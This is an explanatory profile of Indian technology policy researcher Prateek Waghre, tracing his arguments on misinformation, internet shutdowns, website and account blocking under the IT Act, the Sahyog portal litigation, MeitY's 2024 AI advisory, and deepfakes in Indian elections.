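# Prateek Waghre on India's technology and AI policy

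## Waghre's career, misinformation research and the Indian rules at issue

Prateek Waghre is an Indian technology policy researcher who writes mainly about what people may say online, who decides this, and how false or harmful information spreads. Waghre worked in the internet industry for about a decade before turning to policy, then led the Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), a digital-rights organisation in New Delhi. Waghre later became a fellow at Tech Policy Press, a non-profit publication on technology and democracy. Many of the rules Waghre writes about come from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which drafts most of India's internet and AI regulation.

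### From Akamai to the Internet Freedom Foundation

Waghre took an engineering degree at the Manipal Institute of Technology, developed applications at Accenture and edited WATBlog, a technology site. Waghre then spent eight years in consulting and product management at Akamai, according to a staff profile from the Takshashila Institution, a Bangalore think tank. Akamai runs a content delivery network, which stores copies of websites on servers around the world so that pages load quickly for users nearby. After Akamai, Waghre was a research analyst in Takshashila's High Tech Geopolitics Programme from 2019 to 2022.

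Waghre next worked for the Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), which grew out of a volunteer campaign for net neutrality, the principle that telecom companies should treat all internet traffic alike. IFF campaigns against censorship and surveillance and has fought both in court since its launch in 2016. Ars Electronica's *Internet Freedom Foundation* (2022) lists Waghre as policy director under Apar Gupta, the lawyer who co-founded the organisation. Gupta stepped down as executive director in the second half of 2023, and Waghre took over. IFF litigates and files submissions in its own name, so its positions from those years are not necessarily Waghre's.

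Waghre left IFF around the start of November 2024, after roughly a year in charge. IFF published its farewell on 2 November, and Gupta returned that month as founder director. In January 2025, *Tech Policy Press Names New Editors and 2025 Reporting Fellows* (Hendrix, Lennett and Iyer, 2025) listed Waghre among nine new fellows and described the IFF job as a former one. The fellowship seems to have lasted a year, since *Tech Policy Press Announces 2026 Fellows* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) lists ten fellows for the following cohort, including Gupta but not Waghre. Waghre's current work is unclear, as the contributor biography at Tech Policy Press lists no post after IFF.

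### Information disorder

Waghre has run a newsletter through most of these job changes. He started it in 2020 as *MisDisMal-Information*, a title that combines three terms. Misinformation is false but shared without intent to harm, disinformation is false and spread in order to harm, and malinformation is true but used to harm, as when someone publishes a private address to send a mob there. Claire Wardle and Hossein Derakhshan popularised the scheme in a 2017 report for the Council of Europe, with "information disorder" as the umbrella term. The distinctions matter for regulation because a rule against false statements does not cover malinformation, and a rule that punishes anyone who forwards a falsehood will mostly catch people who believed it.

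Waghre first said the newsletter would track information disorder "largely from an Indian perspective". The title of one issue, "Of it's (not just) the false information…", fairly summarises the direction of his work. The newsletter later took the name *The Information Ecologist* and a wider scope, and Waghre now promises to cover performative politics and professional incentives as well as misinformation and disinformation. The ecological metaphor shifts attention from single false posts to the conditions that reward people for making, repeating and arguing about them.

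A newspaper column from the Takshashila years shows the reasoning behind that move. Waghre writes that rumours, propaganda and lies are as old as humanity, but that social media platforms changed how fast they travel and therefore their impact. Waghre argues against relying on platforms alone to fix the problem, because that would be "addressing a demand-side problem through exclusive supply-side measures". Supply here means the posts and the services that carry them, while demand means the readiness of readers to believe and forward them and of news organisations to amplify them. Waghre also rejects weakening the encryption of messaging services so that police could read or trace messages, a remedy then popular with officials, arguing that surveillance will not stop people lying to each other.

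That leaves readers, who would have to be more sceptical of new information, and media organisations, which would have to lose their incentive to amplify. Waghre offered little hope of either change in the short to medium term. His account of the problem is more persuasive than his solution, because he ends the column by saying what must change but not who could bring it about.

Later research from Bihar, a state in eastern India, suggests that the demand side of misinformation is even harder to address. In Rediff's *India's Misinformation Problem Is Deeply Social* (2025), a researcher who tested media-literacy teaching there describes information moving through families, caste groups and local WhatsApp communities. Children learn to defer to elders, so nobody questions what an uncle forwards. This supports Waghre's claim that content is only part of the problem, but it also weakens the case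 for relying on individual scepticism. A young person who doubts a forwarded message may be doubting a relative, which is difficult however good they are at checking facts.

Correcting misinformation after it spreads also has limits. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Waghre told the German broadcaster DW that people kept recycling old videos and memes, and that some remained unsure what to believe even after fact-checkers had debunked them. Takshashila Institution's *Prateek Waghre mentioned in DW on COVID misinformation* reports the remark. If he is right, a fact-check corrects less than it seems to, because the same clip comes back to new viewers, or to earlier ones who are now generally unsure what to believe. This was an observation, and Waghre did not say how many people stayed unsure.

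Platforms also bear responsibility, because they determine how fast content circulates and decide what to remove. Waghre said of Twitter's disinformation policy that a company which acts only under public pressure is following no principle, and that its decisions will look arbitrary. The comment appears in Takshashila Institution's *Prateek Waghre quoted in The Quint on Twitter's disinformation policy*. Waghre makes the same complaint about the government, arguing that power over speech needs stated grounds.

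Waghre's argument had become more tentative by 2023. Waghre, by then at IFF, had just spent three weeks in the United States on a State Department exchange about disinformation, with participants from India, Australia and Japan. In an interview with SPAN (2023), a magazine published by the US embassy in New Delhi, Waghre said that propaganda is old and that advertising, news and entertainment have long competed for people's attention, but that the speed and scale of information and the number of people able to produce it had changed. Waghre also said, without taking a side, that some researchers regard false information as a threat to democracy in itself, while others regard it as a symptom of deeper problems, such as existing social divisions and low information literacy.

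If false posts are themselves the threat, removing them quickly does good, and a government can make a case for wide powers to do it. If they are symptoms of existing divisions, removal leaves those divisions in place and gives officials a new power they can misuse. The earlier column leans towards the second view, as does most of Waghre's later writing on regulation, but the interview leaves the question open.

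Waghre's advice to institutions was more definite: "Academia needs to speed up, and the media needs to slow down." For academia, Waghre relied on the paper *Stewardship of Global Collective Behavior*, which called for researchers to treat the information ecosystem as a crisis discipline, a field that, like conservation biology, has to give advice before all its evidence is in. Waghre wanted the media to think more about framing, missing context and whether a story deserves amplification at all, but conceded that journalists already wrestle with these questions and that the industry's incentives for speed work against them. This is the clearest example of what the newsletter means by professional incentives, since a reporter who spends another day checking a rumour can lose the story to a rival.

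This early material gives less space to political incentives. Waghre's Tech Policy Press biography lists two research interests that address them: how states try to impose their will on the information ecosystem, and how parts of society exploit the openness of digital spaces. By that description, a government participates in the system it proposes to regulate.

### Internet shutdowns

Waghre's other subject at Takshashila was internet shutdowns, in which a government orders telecom operators to cut off access in an area, usually on grounds of public order. In *Look at the numbers*, a column from December 2019, Waghre asked whether a country with a slowing economy and a "Digital India" programme could afford them. The column listed the documented shutdowns in India each year: 3 in 2012, then 5, 6, 14, 31 and 79 in the following years, 134 in 2018, and 91 in 2019 with some weeks still to go.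 The total was 363 in eight years, and the annual count rose more than twentyfold between 2014 and 2018. Waghre wrote that protests against the Citizenship (Amendment) Act, which eased the path to citizenship for non-Muslim migrants from three neighbouring countries, were leading to new shutdowns in Meerut, Aligarh, Assam and elsewhere.

The figures show that shutdowns, once exceptional, had become routine. They are a weaker measure of harm, because a count gives the same weight to a few hours without mobile data in one district as to the blackout in Jammu and Kashmir that began in August 2019, after which full 4G service did not return to the whole territory until February 2021. The count also includes only documented shutdowns, so better record-keeping may explain part of the twentyfold rise, but hardly all of it.

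Waghre's second argument was that a government which keeps using shutdowns against bad actors gets less from each one and ends up hurting ordinary users. He made it in a documentary by the broadcaster CNA, which Takshashila Institution's *Prateek Waghre featured in a documentary on Internet Shutdowns in India* summarises. The argument is plausible, since people who expect a shutdown can prepare for it, but proving it would require a before-and-after comparison. The government had not made one either. A parliamentary standing committee found that it had used shutdowns without assessing their impact on citizens and the economy, and recommended a detailed study. The finding means that officials were claiming a public-safety benefit they had never measured, though it does not show that shutdowns fail.

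*Let The Net Work 2.0*, from the People's Archive of Rural India, now provides better data. It sorts the internet shutdowns of 2023 and 2024 by cause and duration, and separates preventive shutdowns, which officials order before any unrest, from reactive ones. It also traces the law from the first recorded shutdown, ordered in 2010 under Section 144, a general power to prevent disorder, to dedicated suspension rules in 2024.

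### Safe harbour, blocking orders and the IT Rules

Telecom law governs shutdowns. The main statute for individual posts and accounts is the Information Technology Act, 2000 (IT Act), which works in two ways.

The first is indirect. Section 79 protects intermediaries, the services that carry or host other people's content, from liability for what their users post. Under section 79(3)(b), a company loses this protection, known as safe harbour, if it leaves unlawful material up after a court order or a government notice. A notice does not itself remove the material, but a company that ignores it may have to defend itself in court over what the user posted.

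The second route is a blocking order under section 69A, through which the central government can directly require an intermediary to make content inaccessible. The Act limits the grounds to a list that includes state security and public order. A committee of officials reviews requests, and MeitY issues the orders, which the procedure keeps confidential.

The IT Rules of 2021 set out what intermediaries must do to keep safe harbour. MeitY administers that part, and the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting administers the part on online news and streaming. Ministries can amend the rules without a new Act of Parliament, and MeitY has done so repeatedly, including in 2023 to create a Fact Check Unit for claims about the central government's business. *The 3-Hour Countdown* (Bordoloi, 2026) reports that, since 20 February 2026, platforms have had three hours to remove unlawful content or risk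 losing safe harbour. Ministries and police send section 79 notices through the Home Ministry's Sahyog portal.

Others besides Waghre have criticized this arrangement. *Internet Blocking and Shutdowns in India and International Human Rights Law* compares India's law and practice with international standards and finds that they fall well short on legality, necessity, proportionality, transparency and remedies.

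### The evidence Waghre uses

Secrecy limits the evidence available to any critic of these powers. Waghre relies heavily on documented cases, such as blocked accounts, company lawsuits and notices that their recipients made public. Several of the 2025 articles listed in Tech Policy Press' *Fellowship Program 2025* cover such subjects, including X's dealings with the Indian government and the failure of courts and the legislature to restrain a crackdown on speech. These cases prove that officials used a power in a particular way, but not how often they do so, because the public learns only of cases that somebody chose to disclose or contest.

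Waghre also analyzes the wording of rules, as in an article on one Indian state's proposals to regulate speech and in comments on MeitY's 2024 advisory to AI companies. Anyone can read the text of these rules, and a vague definition or the lack of an appeal process is a fault even if no official has yet exploited it. Claims about how officials will apply the rules are predictions.

On deepfakes, Waghre has drawn on what observers saw during elections. Their observations are good evidence of what campaigns produced and circulated, but don't reliably show whether it changed any votes. Waghre's argument about state-backed AI rests largely on the record of earlier government technology projects. Its strength depends on how closely a new programme resembles the old ones in its funding, its legal basis and the people who run it.

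## What documented cases show about control of online speech

In a series of articles for Tech Policy Press in 2025, Waghre argued that India's rules on online speech are weak and that officials apply them selectively. Governments and their political allies add informal pressure, from tax inspections to mob violence, and pay influencers for favourable messages. Legislatures and courts do little to restrain this and sometimes encourage it. The opening article, on the regulatory framework, is probably *A Lack of Sense, and Censor-ability in India*, which appeared by early April 2025. Waghre covered the same ground that month as a guest on the content moderation podcast Ctrl-Alt-Speech, in the episode *Can't Take(down) A Joke?*. He called the situation "stable dysfunction", meaning that people have got used to each kind of restriction even as officials keep escalating.

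### Two amendments to the IT Rules

Before 2022, intermediaries had to tell users not to post certain kinds of content, such as obscene material or impersonation. An amendment that year required intermediaries to make reasonable efforts to stop users from posting it. Waghre told Ctrl-Alt-Speech that the new duty was poorly defined and that officials had already cited it when they wanted posts removed. When an official objects to a post that is still up, a company will find it much harder to prove that it made reasonable efforts than to prove that it informed its users.

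Under the 2023 amendment, if a government-appointed Fact Check Unit flagged a statement about the central government as fake, false or misleading, intermediaries had to act on it or risk losing their safe harbour. A ministry knows best whether it has cancelled an exam, which is a reason for it to publish corrections, but it can do that without any power over the post. "Misleading" also covers arguments about inflation or a military operation, in which the government is a party.

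On the podcast, Waghre objected to the rule's broad wording. The rule covered hosting companies and domain name services, which browsers rely on to find websites, although people discussed it as a matter for social networks. To act against one false sentence, a domain name service would have to make the whole site unreachable. IFF, where Waghre was then policy director, objected in April 2023 that letting a government unit decide what was authentic bypassed natural justice, which includes the principle that nobody should judge their own case.

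Kunal Kamra, a stand-up comedian and critic of the ruling Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), brought the first court challenge, and press associations followed. The Bombay High Court split in January 2024, then struck the rule down that September after a third judge sided with the petitioners. Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *From Intermediaries to Individuals* gives the grounds as vagueness, inadequate procedure and an excessive burden on digital speech. The government appealed to the Supreme Court, which had not taken up the case when Waghre described it in April 2025.

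The judgment did not affect the fact-check units that police forces run. Waghre reported in *India's Information Politics In A Geopolitical Conflict* (2025) that IFF had found these units across the country through right-to-information requests, and that many lacked clear procedures or independent oversight. People have more to fear when the police label their posts fake than when a newspaper does, because the police can also open a criminal case.

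### The blocking of Vikatan

Waghre's most detailed case is Vikatan, a long-established Tamil-language magazine. In February 2025 it published a cartoon of Prime Minister Narendra Modi in chains beside Donald Trump, a comment on Modi's visit to the United States. K. Annamalai, then the BJP's leader in the state of Tamil Nadu, wrote to a junior minister at the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting. On 15 February readers found they could not open any part of the magazine's website. The magazine had received no notice, and at first nobody knew who had ordered the block. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology denied responsibility, and The Hindu later reported that the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting had issued the order.

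A day after the block, that ministry called the magazine to a hearing before an Inter-Departmental Committee, a panel of officials set up under the IT Rules. The notice concerned the cartoon and reportedly did not mention the website. The committee, whose proceedings are confidential, ruled against the magazine, which then went to the Madras High Court. In an interim order, the court allowed the website to return on condition that Vikatan take down the cartoon until the judges decided whether it was lawful.

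In *Carrots, Sticks and Shaping Speech in India* (2025), Waghre welcomed the website's return but called the outcome a net negative, because the cartoon was offline, as the ministry had wanted, although no court had found anything wrong with it. On the podcast he described the government as going a hundred feet forward and then stepping back five, or perhaps ten. He thought the ministry should have held its hearing while the site and the cartoon were still up, and that a hearing over a cartoon was absurd in any case.

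This is persuasive because the order of events made the condition harder for Vikatan to refuse. A publisher with its entire site offline loses readers and income every day, so it may accept a condition that it would have fought at a hearing held before the block. The block gave the ministry bargaining power whether or not officials intended this. A defender of the court could reply that the condition is temporary and that judges often impose a compromise while they hear a case. That defence is weaker for a topical cartoon, because if the publisher wins a year later, people will have forgotten the visit the cartoon joked about.

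Human Rights Watch's *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026) describes draft rules that may soon give committees of this kind more work. The committee would review anything the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting referred to it and recommend measures ranging from an apology to a takedown.

### Suppression and projection during the May 2025 conflict

Waghre sorts what he calls India's information politics into two overlapping categories. Information suppression, mostly carried out by the state, covers internet shutdowns, blocked sites and accounts, and prosecutions for speech. Narrative projection means spreading favourable messages and attacking critics. It comes from party accounts, television channels, coordinated networks and unpaid enthusiasts, so a particular campaign is difficult to trace to a politician. Waghre adds that no official doctrine sets any of this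 out, and that much of the projection is spontaneous.

Gunmen attacked tourists at Pahalgam, in Kashmir, on 22 April 2025, and India and Pakistan fought for four days in early May. Indian television falsely reported territorial gains in Pakistan. Online crowds abused India's foreign secretary and his family after he announced that the fighting had paused. They also abused a widow of one of the attack's victims after she asked people not to turn on Muslims and Kashmiris.

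The government blocked the news site The Wire over a story, first published by CNN, that cited a French defence ministry source on the possible loss of Rafale fighter jets. Internet providers again blocked the whole site, some more thoroughly than others, so some readers accused The Wire of inventing the block. Asked by The Wire for an explanation, the Indian ministry cited technical limitations. This is partly fair, since a provider can generally see which site a user visits over an encrypted connection but not which page. It does not explain why the ministry contacted the providers before the publisher. The Wire got its site back after agreeing to remove the story, while CNN's original apparently drew no action.

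Waghre found some wartime restrictions understandable, such as the government telling broadcasters not to report troop movements. He objected to measures such as an advisory of 8 May, in which the government relied on the 2022 amendment to tell streaming services and intermediaries to drop all content originating in Pakistan. Defenders compared this to the European Union's ban on Russian state media after the invasion of Ukraine. The comparison is imperfect, because the EU named particular outlets in a published regulation, which one of them then challenged in court.

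He also thinks the suppression hurt India abroad. Once somebody documents a block, anyone in the world can see it, and the Indian government cannot control how they interpret it. If these impressions are negative overall, the country has what Waghre calls a reputational debt, which he suggests changes too slowly for a government to reduce during a crisis. The idea is reasonable, but he does not measure it, and it would be hard to separate the effect of India's record on speech from everything else that shaped foreign opinion in May 2025. Waghre does not rely much on it, and he ends by arguing that suppression and intimidation are bad tools of administration regardless of how they look.

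### How much blocking there is

The government told Parliament that over 47,000 URLs were blocked under the IT Act between 2018 and 2024. Waghre says most of these blocks were probably not political, so the figure is weak evidence of how much dissent is suppressed. He cites it because outsiders cannot check the blocks. The government publicises some, such as those of Chinese apps and Pakistani YouTube channels, when it expects political credit, which Waghre calls "a transparency of convenience". Other blocking orders stay confidential, and Verfassungsblog (2026) reports that officials often refuse to show them even to the owner of the blocked page. The maker of Dowry Calculator, a satirical website, fought in court for years to see the reasons it was blocked.

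On 8 May 2025, X said it had been ordered to block over 8,000 accounts in India, including those of international news organisations, or face fines and the imprisonment of its local staff. X had an interest in presenting the orders as excessive, and without the full list outsiders cannot tell how many of the accounts had posted about the conflict. X's government affairs account was then unavailable in India for a day, though government sources told the journalist Aditi Agrawal that no order had covered it.

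Free Speech Collective's *Free Speech in India 2025* (2025) counts 785 blocking orders from MeitY in January and February 2025. This figure is hard to compare with counts of blocked URLs or accounts, because one order can cover many URLs and one account can hold thousands of posts. Individual cases show how a block works from the publisher's side. In the Vikatan and The Wire cases, the ministry took a whole site offline over one item and had the item removed as a condition of restoring the site. These cases don't show how common this is, since small sites that gave in quietly would be missing from any such list.

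### Pressure and payment outside the rules

Nobody appears to have tried to remove the comedy special that Kunal Kamra posted to YouTube on 23 March 2025. In it, he hinted that Eknath Shinde, a deputy chief minister of Maharashtra, was a traitor for switching alliances. But members of Shinde's party, a faction of the Shiv Sena, wrecked the Mumbai studio where Kamra had recorded it. The Wire reported, from CCTV footage and witnesses, that police were present and did not step in, although they later arrested some of the attackers. City officials then demolished what they called illegal structures at the venue, which closed for a time. Police opened a case against Kamra and summoned people who had only been in the audience. Kamra's profile also temporarily disappeared from BookMyShow, the largest ticketing site, after a party official complained, though the company implied that it had not removed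 the profile.

The video stayed up and presumably gained viewers, as usually happens when people try to suppress something (the "Streisand effect"). Waghre accepts that this happens in single episodes. He hypothesizes that repeated episodes show people what the state and its allies are able and willing to do, so fewer people take the risk over the years. He told Ctrl-Alt-Speech that very few Indian comedians still do political material, and that the public describes those who do as brave.

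In a more recent case, by contrast, a block drew attention to a film. Khandekar (2026), in *How India's blocking of a film exposing real-life police abuses backfired*, reports that after the government blocked *Satluj*, a film about the activist Jaswant Singh Khalra, on national security grounds, hundreds of people came to a screening in one Punjab village and a grassroots movement grew around the ban. This is good evidence that blocking an existing film can fail to suppress it. Waghre's hypothesis, however, is about the films and jokes that nobody makes, which a list of famous cases cannot count. Measuring those would take something like a survey of comedians or a record of their material over several years.

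Governments can influence online speech by withdrawing financial benefits or by offering them. In January 2025 The Reporters' Collective, a group of investigative journalists, said that tax authorities had cancelled its non-profit status on the ground that journalism serves no public purpose. Uttar Pradesh, Haryana, Punjab, Karnataka and Himachal Pradesh have adopted policies of paying influencers to publicise government schemes. Waghre, drawing on an analysis by IFF, notes that most of the policies did not require influencers to disclose the payment, and that many let officials cancel a deal over "objectionable" posts. He expects creators to avoid criticising governments for fear of losing such work or never getting it. He groups the central government's $1 billion creator fund, announced in March 2025, with these policies. The fund is weaker evidence, since supporting an industry is different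 from buying publicity, and its effect on speech depends heavily on who chooses the recipients.

Waghre does not treat any of this as unique to the BJP. The regional party that then governed Tamil Nadu repeatedly tried to detain a hostile YouTuber under a preventive detention law, and Telangana, under the Congress party, arrested two journalists over remarks about its chief minister. These examples make the argument harder to dismiss as opposition to one government, and they suggest that a change of government would not fix the problem.

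### Legislatures and courts

The last article in the series, *India's Courts and Legislature Fail to Rein in Speech Crackdown* (Waghre, 2025), examines why other institutions do not stop this. It cites a public security bill, passed by Maharashtra's assembly in July 2025, that defines unlawful activity to include spoken or written words that "tend to interfere" with public order. Nearly 80 civil society groups had sent 18 concerns to the committee studying the bill, many of which the committee's report did not address. State legislatures sit for an average of only 20 days a year. In the national Parliament, an online gaming bill went from being almost unknown to receiving presidential assent in 96 hours.

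The public may not resist much either. Waghre cites a survey by the group Future of Free Speech in which about 55% of Indian respondents supported government restrictions on speech critical of their religion, 56% on speech critical of minorities and 37% on criticism of government policy. In a Pew Research Center survey, more Indians thought they had freedoms such as a free press than thought those freedoms were important. Waghre calls the surveys indicative rather than definitive. The 37% figure could even be encouraging, since most respondents did not endorse restrictions on political criticism, the kind of speech at stake in nearly all of his cases.

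Waghre returns several times to the case of Ali Khan Mahmudabad, a professor who wrote two Facebook posts during the May conflict. The posts supported the military response but questioned all-out war and urged people to reject hatred. The women's commission of the state of Haryana accused Mahmudabad of disparaging women in uniform, among other things, and police arrested the professor. The Supreme Court granted bail, but on conditions that in Waghre's view silenced Mahmudabad, and it ordered a special police team to investigate the posts for a double meaning. The court later became more protective. It limited the team to the two existing complaints, stopped it from issuing repeated summonses and told a trial court not to frame charges. Waghre argues that the court had itself prolonged the ordeal by creating the team.

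Waghre finds a similar pattern in other cases from that summer, in which the Supreme Court gave a defendant some relief and then lamented the state of social media or asked the government to regulate it. When the court granted relief to Wajahat Khan, for example, the bench asked why there were no guidelines for citizens' posts. Waghre calls the judiciary "unreliable and inconsistent", which fits the evidence because courts do sometimes restrain the executive, as the Bombay High Court did when it struck down the Fact Check Unit.

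### The Sahyog portal and X's lawsuit

The largest dispute is about the section 79(3)(b) notices that officials send through the Sahyog portal. X sued in the Karnataka High Court in 2025, arguing that the section only describes when a company loses safe harbour. To order removals, X said, officials must use section 69A, which has limited grounds and a review committee. Waghre agreed that the notices lack even the modest safeguards of section 69A blocking orders, and worried that more and more agencies could send them. The railways ministry gained the power to send notices in December 2024 and soon used it to target media showing a deadly stampede at New Delhi station.

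The government answered that a notice, unlike a blocking order, carries no penalties and affects only safe harbour, so a company is free to ignore it. Waghre replied that no platform would risk losing safe harbour, which makes the notice a takedown order in practice. According to X's figures, reported in BOOM's *X Corp Appeals Karnataka HC Again, Cites 91% Compliance Rate*, the company received 29,118 government removal requests in the first half of 2025 and complied with 26,641. X could have complied with so many because it feared losing safe harbour, as Waghre argues, or because most of the requests were plainly justified.

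The Sahyog portal's easiest use to defend is against child sexual abuse material, where delay does real harm and nobody defends the content. Hindustan Times' *Sahyog Portal could detect, remove child abuse material* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Supreme Court said it hoped the portal would do much more in this area than it currently can. This is a strong argument for having a fast channel, but a weaker one for letting the same channel carry notices about a stampede without independent review.

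On 24 September 2025 Justice M. Nagaprasanna ruled for the government. He held that the section and its companion rule set a valid standard of diligence for intermediaries, that the portal is a legitimate administrative tool, and that a foreign company cannot invoke the constitutional right to free speech, which belongs to citizens. X had relied on *Shreya Singhal*, a 2015 Supreme Court judgment that protected intermediaries, but Nagaprasanna held that it did not apply because it dealt with earlier rules.

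Gupta (2025), in *How X's Failed Legal Challenge Reshapes Free Speech in India*, objects that the Indians whose posts are removed are citizens, whatever the nationality of the company hosting them. Gupta, a lawyer, also argues that the executive acts as both complainant and judge, and that the ground for removal, material prohibited under any law, is far wider than the limits on speech that the constitution permits. The ruling is most vulnerable on citizenship, because a court could uphold the rest of it and still have to hear the same case from an Indian user.

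Indian petitioners have brought such cases. DigiPub, an association of digital news publishers, appealed alongside X in Karnataka, and Kamra and the lawyer Haresh Jagtiani filed petitions in Bombay. On 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court stayed all four cases while it considered the government's request that it take them over, according to Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*. The Bombay High Court therefore adjourned its two petitions in September without setting a new date, as Benwal reports in *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra* (2026). The Supreme Court had not announced a decision on the transfer by mid-October.

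The stay paused the lawsuits, but the portal kept operating. LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026) reports that in August X asked the court to modify a direction that it join the portal. *Bid to eliminate the messenger* (Singh, 2026), published the same month, describes officials using section 79(3)(b) to have posts removed from Meta's platforms and X, with little explanation or legal recourse for the people who wrote them.

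## What rule texts and elections show about AI-generated content

In February 2024 Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior minister at MeitY, applied India's rules on intermediaries, which were written for posts that people make, to text generated by Google's chatbot Gemini. A journalist had posted a screenshot in which Gemini, asked whether Narendra Modi was a fascist, answered that critics accused him of policies some experts called fascist. Gemini gave no clear answer to the same question about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Chandrasekhar wrote on X that these were "direct violations" of Rule 3(1)(b) of the IT Rules and of several provisions of the criminal code, according to The Tribune's *Netizens allege bias in Google AI tool's response on Modi*.

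Rule 3(1)(b) of the IT Rules contains the "reasonable efforts" duty from 2022, and its list of barred content includes impersonation and misinformation. Waghre, then IFF's executive director, replied in Scroll's *What do a minister's threats against Google's chatbot mean for AI* that the rules "don't say anything about bias". He was right about the text, so a chatbot that treats one leader more harshly than another may be unfair without breaching any item on the list. The minister's best argument would have been that Gemini's answer was misinformation, but Gemini had accurately reported what critics said about Modi.

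It was also unclear whether the rule applied to chatbots. Nikhil Narendran, a technology lawyer, told Scroll that Rule 3(1)(b) deals with third-party information, which a service hosts for someone else, whereas a chatbot composes its own reply after learning from millions of opinions. Waghre said only that there was no consensus on whether chatbots were publishers, which are liable for what they publish, or intermediaries, which have safe harbour. The government has still not settled this. According to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), a minister told Parliament in July 2026 that the answer depends on the nature of the service and its functions.

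Waghre also said that MeitY could amend the rules to ban bias, but asked, "How would detection work?" Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, so a regulator would need to sample many answers and agree on what counts as unbiased. He added that statements like Chandrasekhar's leave every intermediary unsure of the rules. Google's reaction gives this some support. The company said it had "worked quickly to address this issue", according to the Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws*, although nobody had shown that Gemini broke a rule. It may also have been responding to bad publicity.

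### The advisory of March 2024

On 1 March 2024, about a week after the dispute, MeitY issued an advisory on AI, which Sinha (2024) describes in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*. Platforms had to get the ministry's "explicit permission" before offering "unreliable" AI models to users in India. They also had to make sure their systems did not permit bias or discrimination or threaten the electoral process, and to label synthetic media with metadata or identifiers. MeitY wanted a compliance report by 16 March.

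Amber Sinha, a Tech Policy Press fellow like Waghre, argued that an advisory has no statutory force and can only explain existing law. MeitY's advisory cited no law that allowed the ministry to demand prior approval. It also did not define "unreliable". Taken literally, the word covers every large language model, since all of them make mistakes. Google conceded in a statement that Gemini "may not always be reliable".

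After startups protested, Chandrasekhar wrote on 4 March that the advisory applied only to "significant platforms" and that startups were exempt. The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) points out that the advisory itself did not make this distinction. In a second post that day, he presented government permission as a benefit, saying it would protect a company that released an under-tested model if the model produced something unlawful. Sinha asked which law let the government offer that protection, and why startups should have to go without it.

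On 15 March MeitY replaced the advisory. The new version dropped the permission requirement and the compliance report but repeated the other obligations, according to Lexplosion's *MeitY publishes revised advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries*. Waghre later called the first version "ill-conceived" and noted that the minister had never specified how Gemini's answer broke the rules. He published little criticism beyond that, and the detailed legal criticism came from Sinha.

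Chandrasekhar defended the advisory by arguing that Indian users should not be experimented on with unreliable models, and that admitting a product is unreliable does not exempt a company from the law, as Zee Business' *Digital nagriks not to be experimented on with 'unreliable' models, algorithms* reports. With a general election weeks away, it was reasonable to worry about a widely used tool that gave wrong answers about candidates or voting, but a clear warning to users would have dealt with much of that worry. A permission system needs criteria for granting or refusing permission, and MeitY published none, so officials who had just objected to an answer about the prime minister could have decided as they liked.

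The objection about legal force may not hold for much longer. An official said in August 2026 that MeitY might bring in a proposed rule requiring intermediaries to follow its advisories, clarifications and guidelines or risk legal action, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). Under that rule, the ministry could treat a new advisory like the one from March 2024 as binding, unless a court found that the IT Act did not allow it.

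Waghre did not think better drafting would solve the underlying problem. He told Scroll that generative AI had added scale to disinformation, but that disinformation was a problem in itself and many powerful actors had incentives to use it. The Walrus reports that he considers it a secondary question whether deepfakes should count as a separate category. This applies the position of his earlier newsletter to a new technology, and India's elections offer some evidence for it.

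### Synthetic media in Indian elections

Waghre (2026), in *Synthetic Media in Elections and Politics in India*, argues that Indian politicians denounce deepfakes while using them, and that the institutions that should restrain them lack both the capacity and the will. He starts with November 2023, when Prime Minister Modi warned about deepfakes, and reportedly asked OpenAI to flag them, after seeing a video that appeared to show him performing the garba, a traditional dance. The video was real footage of a man known as Modi's lookalike.

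In May 2024, during the general election, Modi called an AI video of himself dancing a "delight" and praised its creativity. Kolkata police had just threatened people who shared a similar video of Mamata Banerjee, the chief minister of West Bengal and a rival of Modi's, which the police called "offensive, malicious, and inciting". Waghre reads Modi's reply as one-upmanship. At the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025, Modi again called for restrictions on deepfakes.

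Waghre uses four terms for political fakes. Darkfakes are realistic and attack their subject, while glowfakes are realistic and flattering. Foefakes and fanfakes are the hostile and admiring versions that nobody would mistake for real footage. The Modi dance video was roughly a fanfake. Parody and fanfakes were common in 2024, and campaigns also used generative AI to automate personal messages to voters and to depict dead politicians endorsing candidates.

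In February 2024, 15 organisations and more than 200 individuals asked the parties to commit publicly to not making deceptive synthetic media. None did, and Waghre said in FairPlanet's *Deepfakes have penetrated India's general election* that neither the BJP nor any other political group had taken a step towards such a pledge. During the campaign, a representative of the opposition Congress party shared a synthetic video of a film actor praising the party. The head of the BJP's IT cell, its online campaign unit, tried to dismiss genuine videos as synthetic, a tactic that doesn't require AI but relies on people knowing that deepfakes exist.

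His strongest case comes from Maharashtra. Late in the evening before polling there in November 2024, the BJP's official account posted what it said were leaked audio recordings implicating several people, including a member of a rival party, in a scam. The fact-checking organisations BOOM and Logically Facts analysed the clips, and at least three appear to be AI-generated. The Election Commission of India took no publicly known action. The posts were still up when Waghre wrote about them in January 2026.

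In 2025, BJP accounts, especially those of the party's Assam and Delhi units, repeatedly posted material demonising Muslims and Congress leaders. Few of these posts, if any, carried the labels the commission had asked for. Other parties used synthetic media against Modi, including a video of his late mother criticising him, but Waghre found nothing from them that was similarly divisive. He also describes Islamophobic campaign videos that the BJP made in 2024 with conventional animation. A rule about synthetic media would not have covered those videos, which complicates the case for regulating AI in particular.

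The commission has issued three advisories. In May 2024 it told parties to remove offending synthetic content within three hours of being notified, without saying who had to notify them or how. In January 2025 it asked for labels. In October 2025 it said that labels must cover at least 10 per cent of the visible area, told parties to keep records of the synthetic content they made, and prohibited the use of anyone's likeness without consent. Waghre finds many of these measures reasonable as written. He doubts the commission as an enforcer, because opposition parties accuse it of favouring the BJP through hurried revisions of the voter rolls, and because it never directly mentioned the Maharashtra clips in its later advisories. The allegations are contested, but the clips are a fair test of the commission's own rule, which it seems to have failed to enforce.

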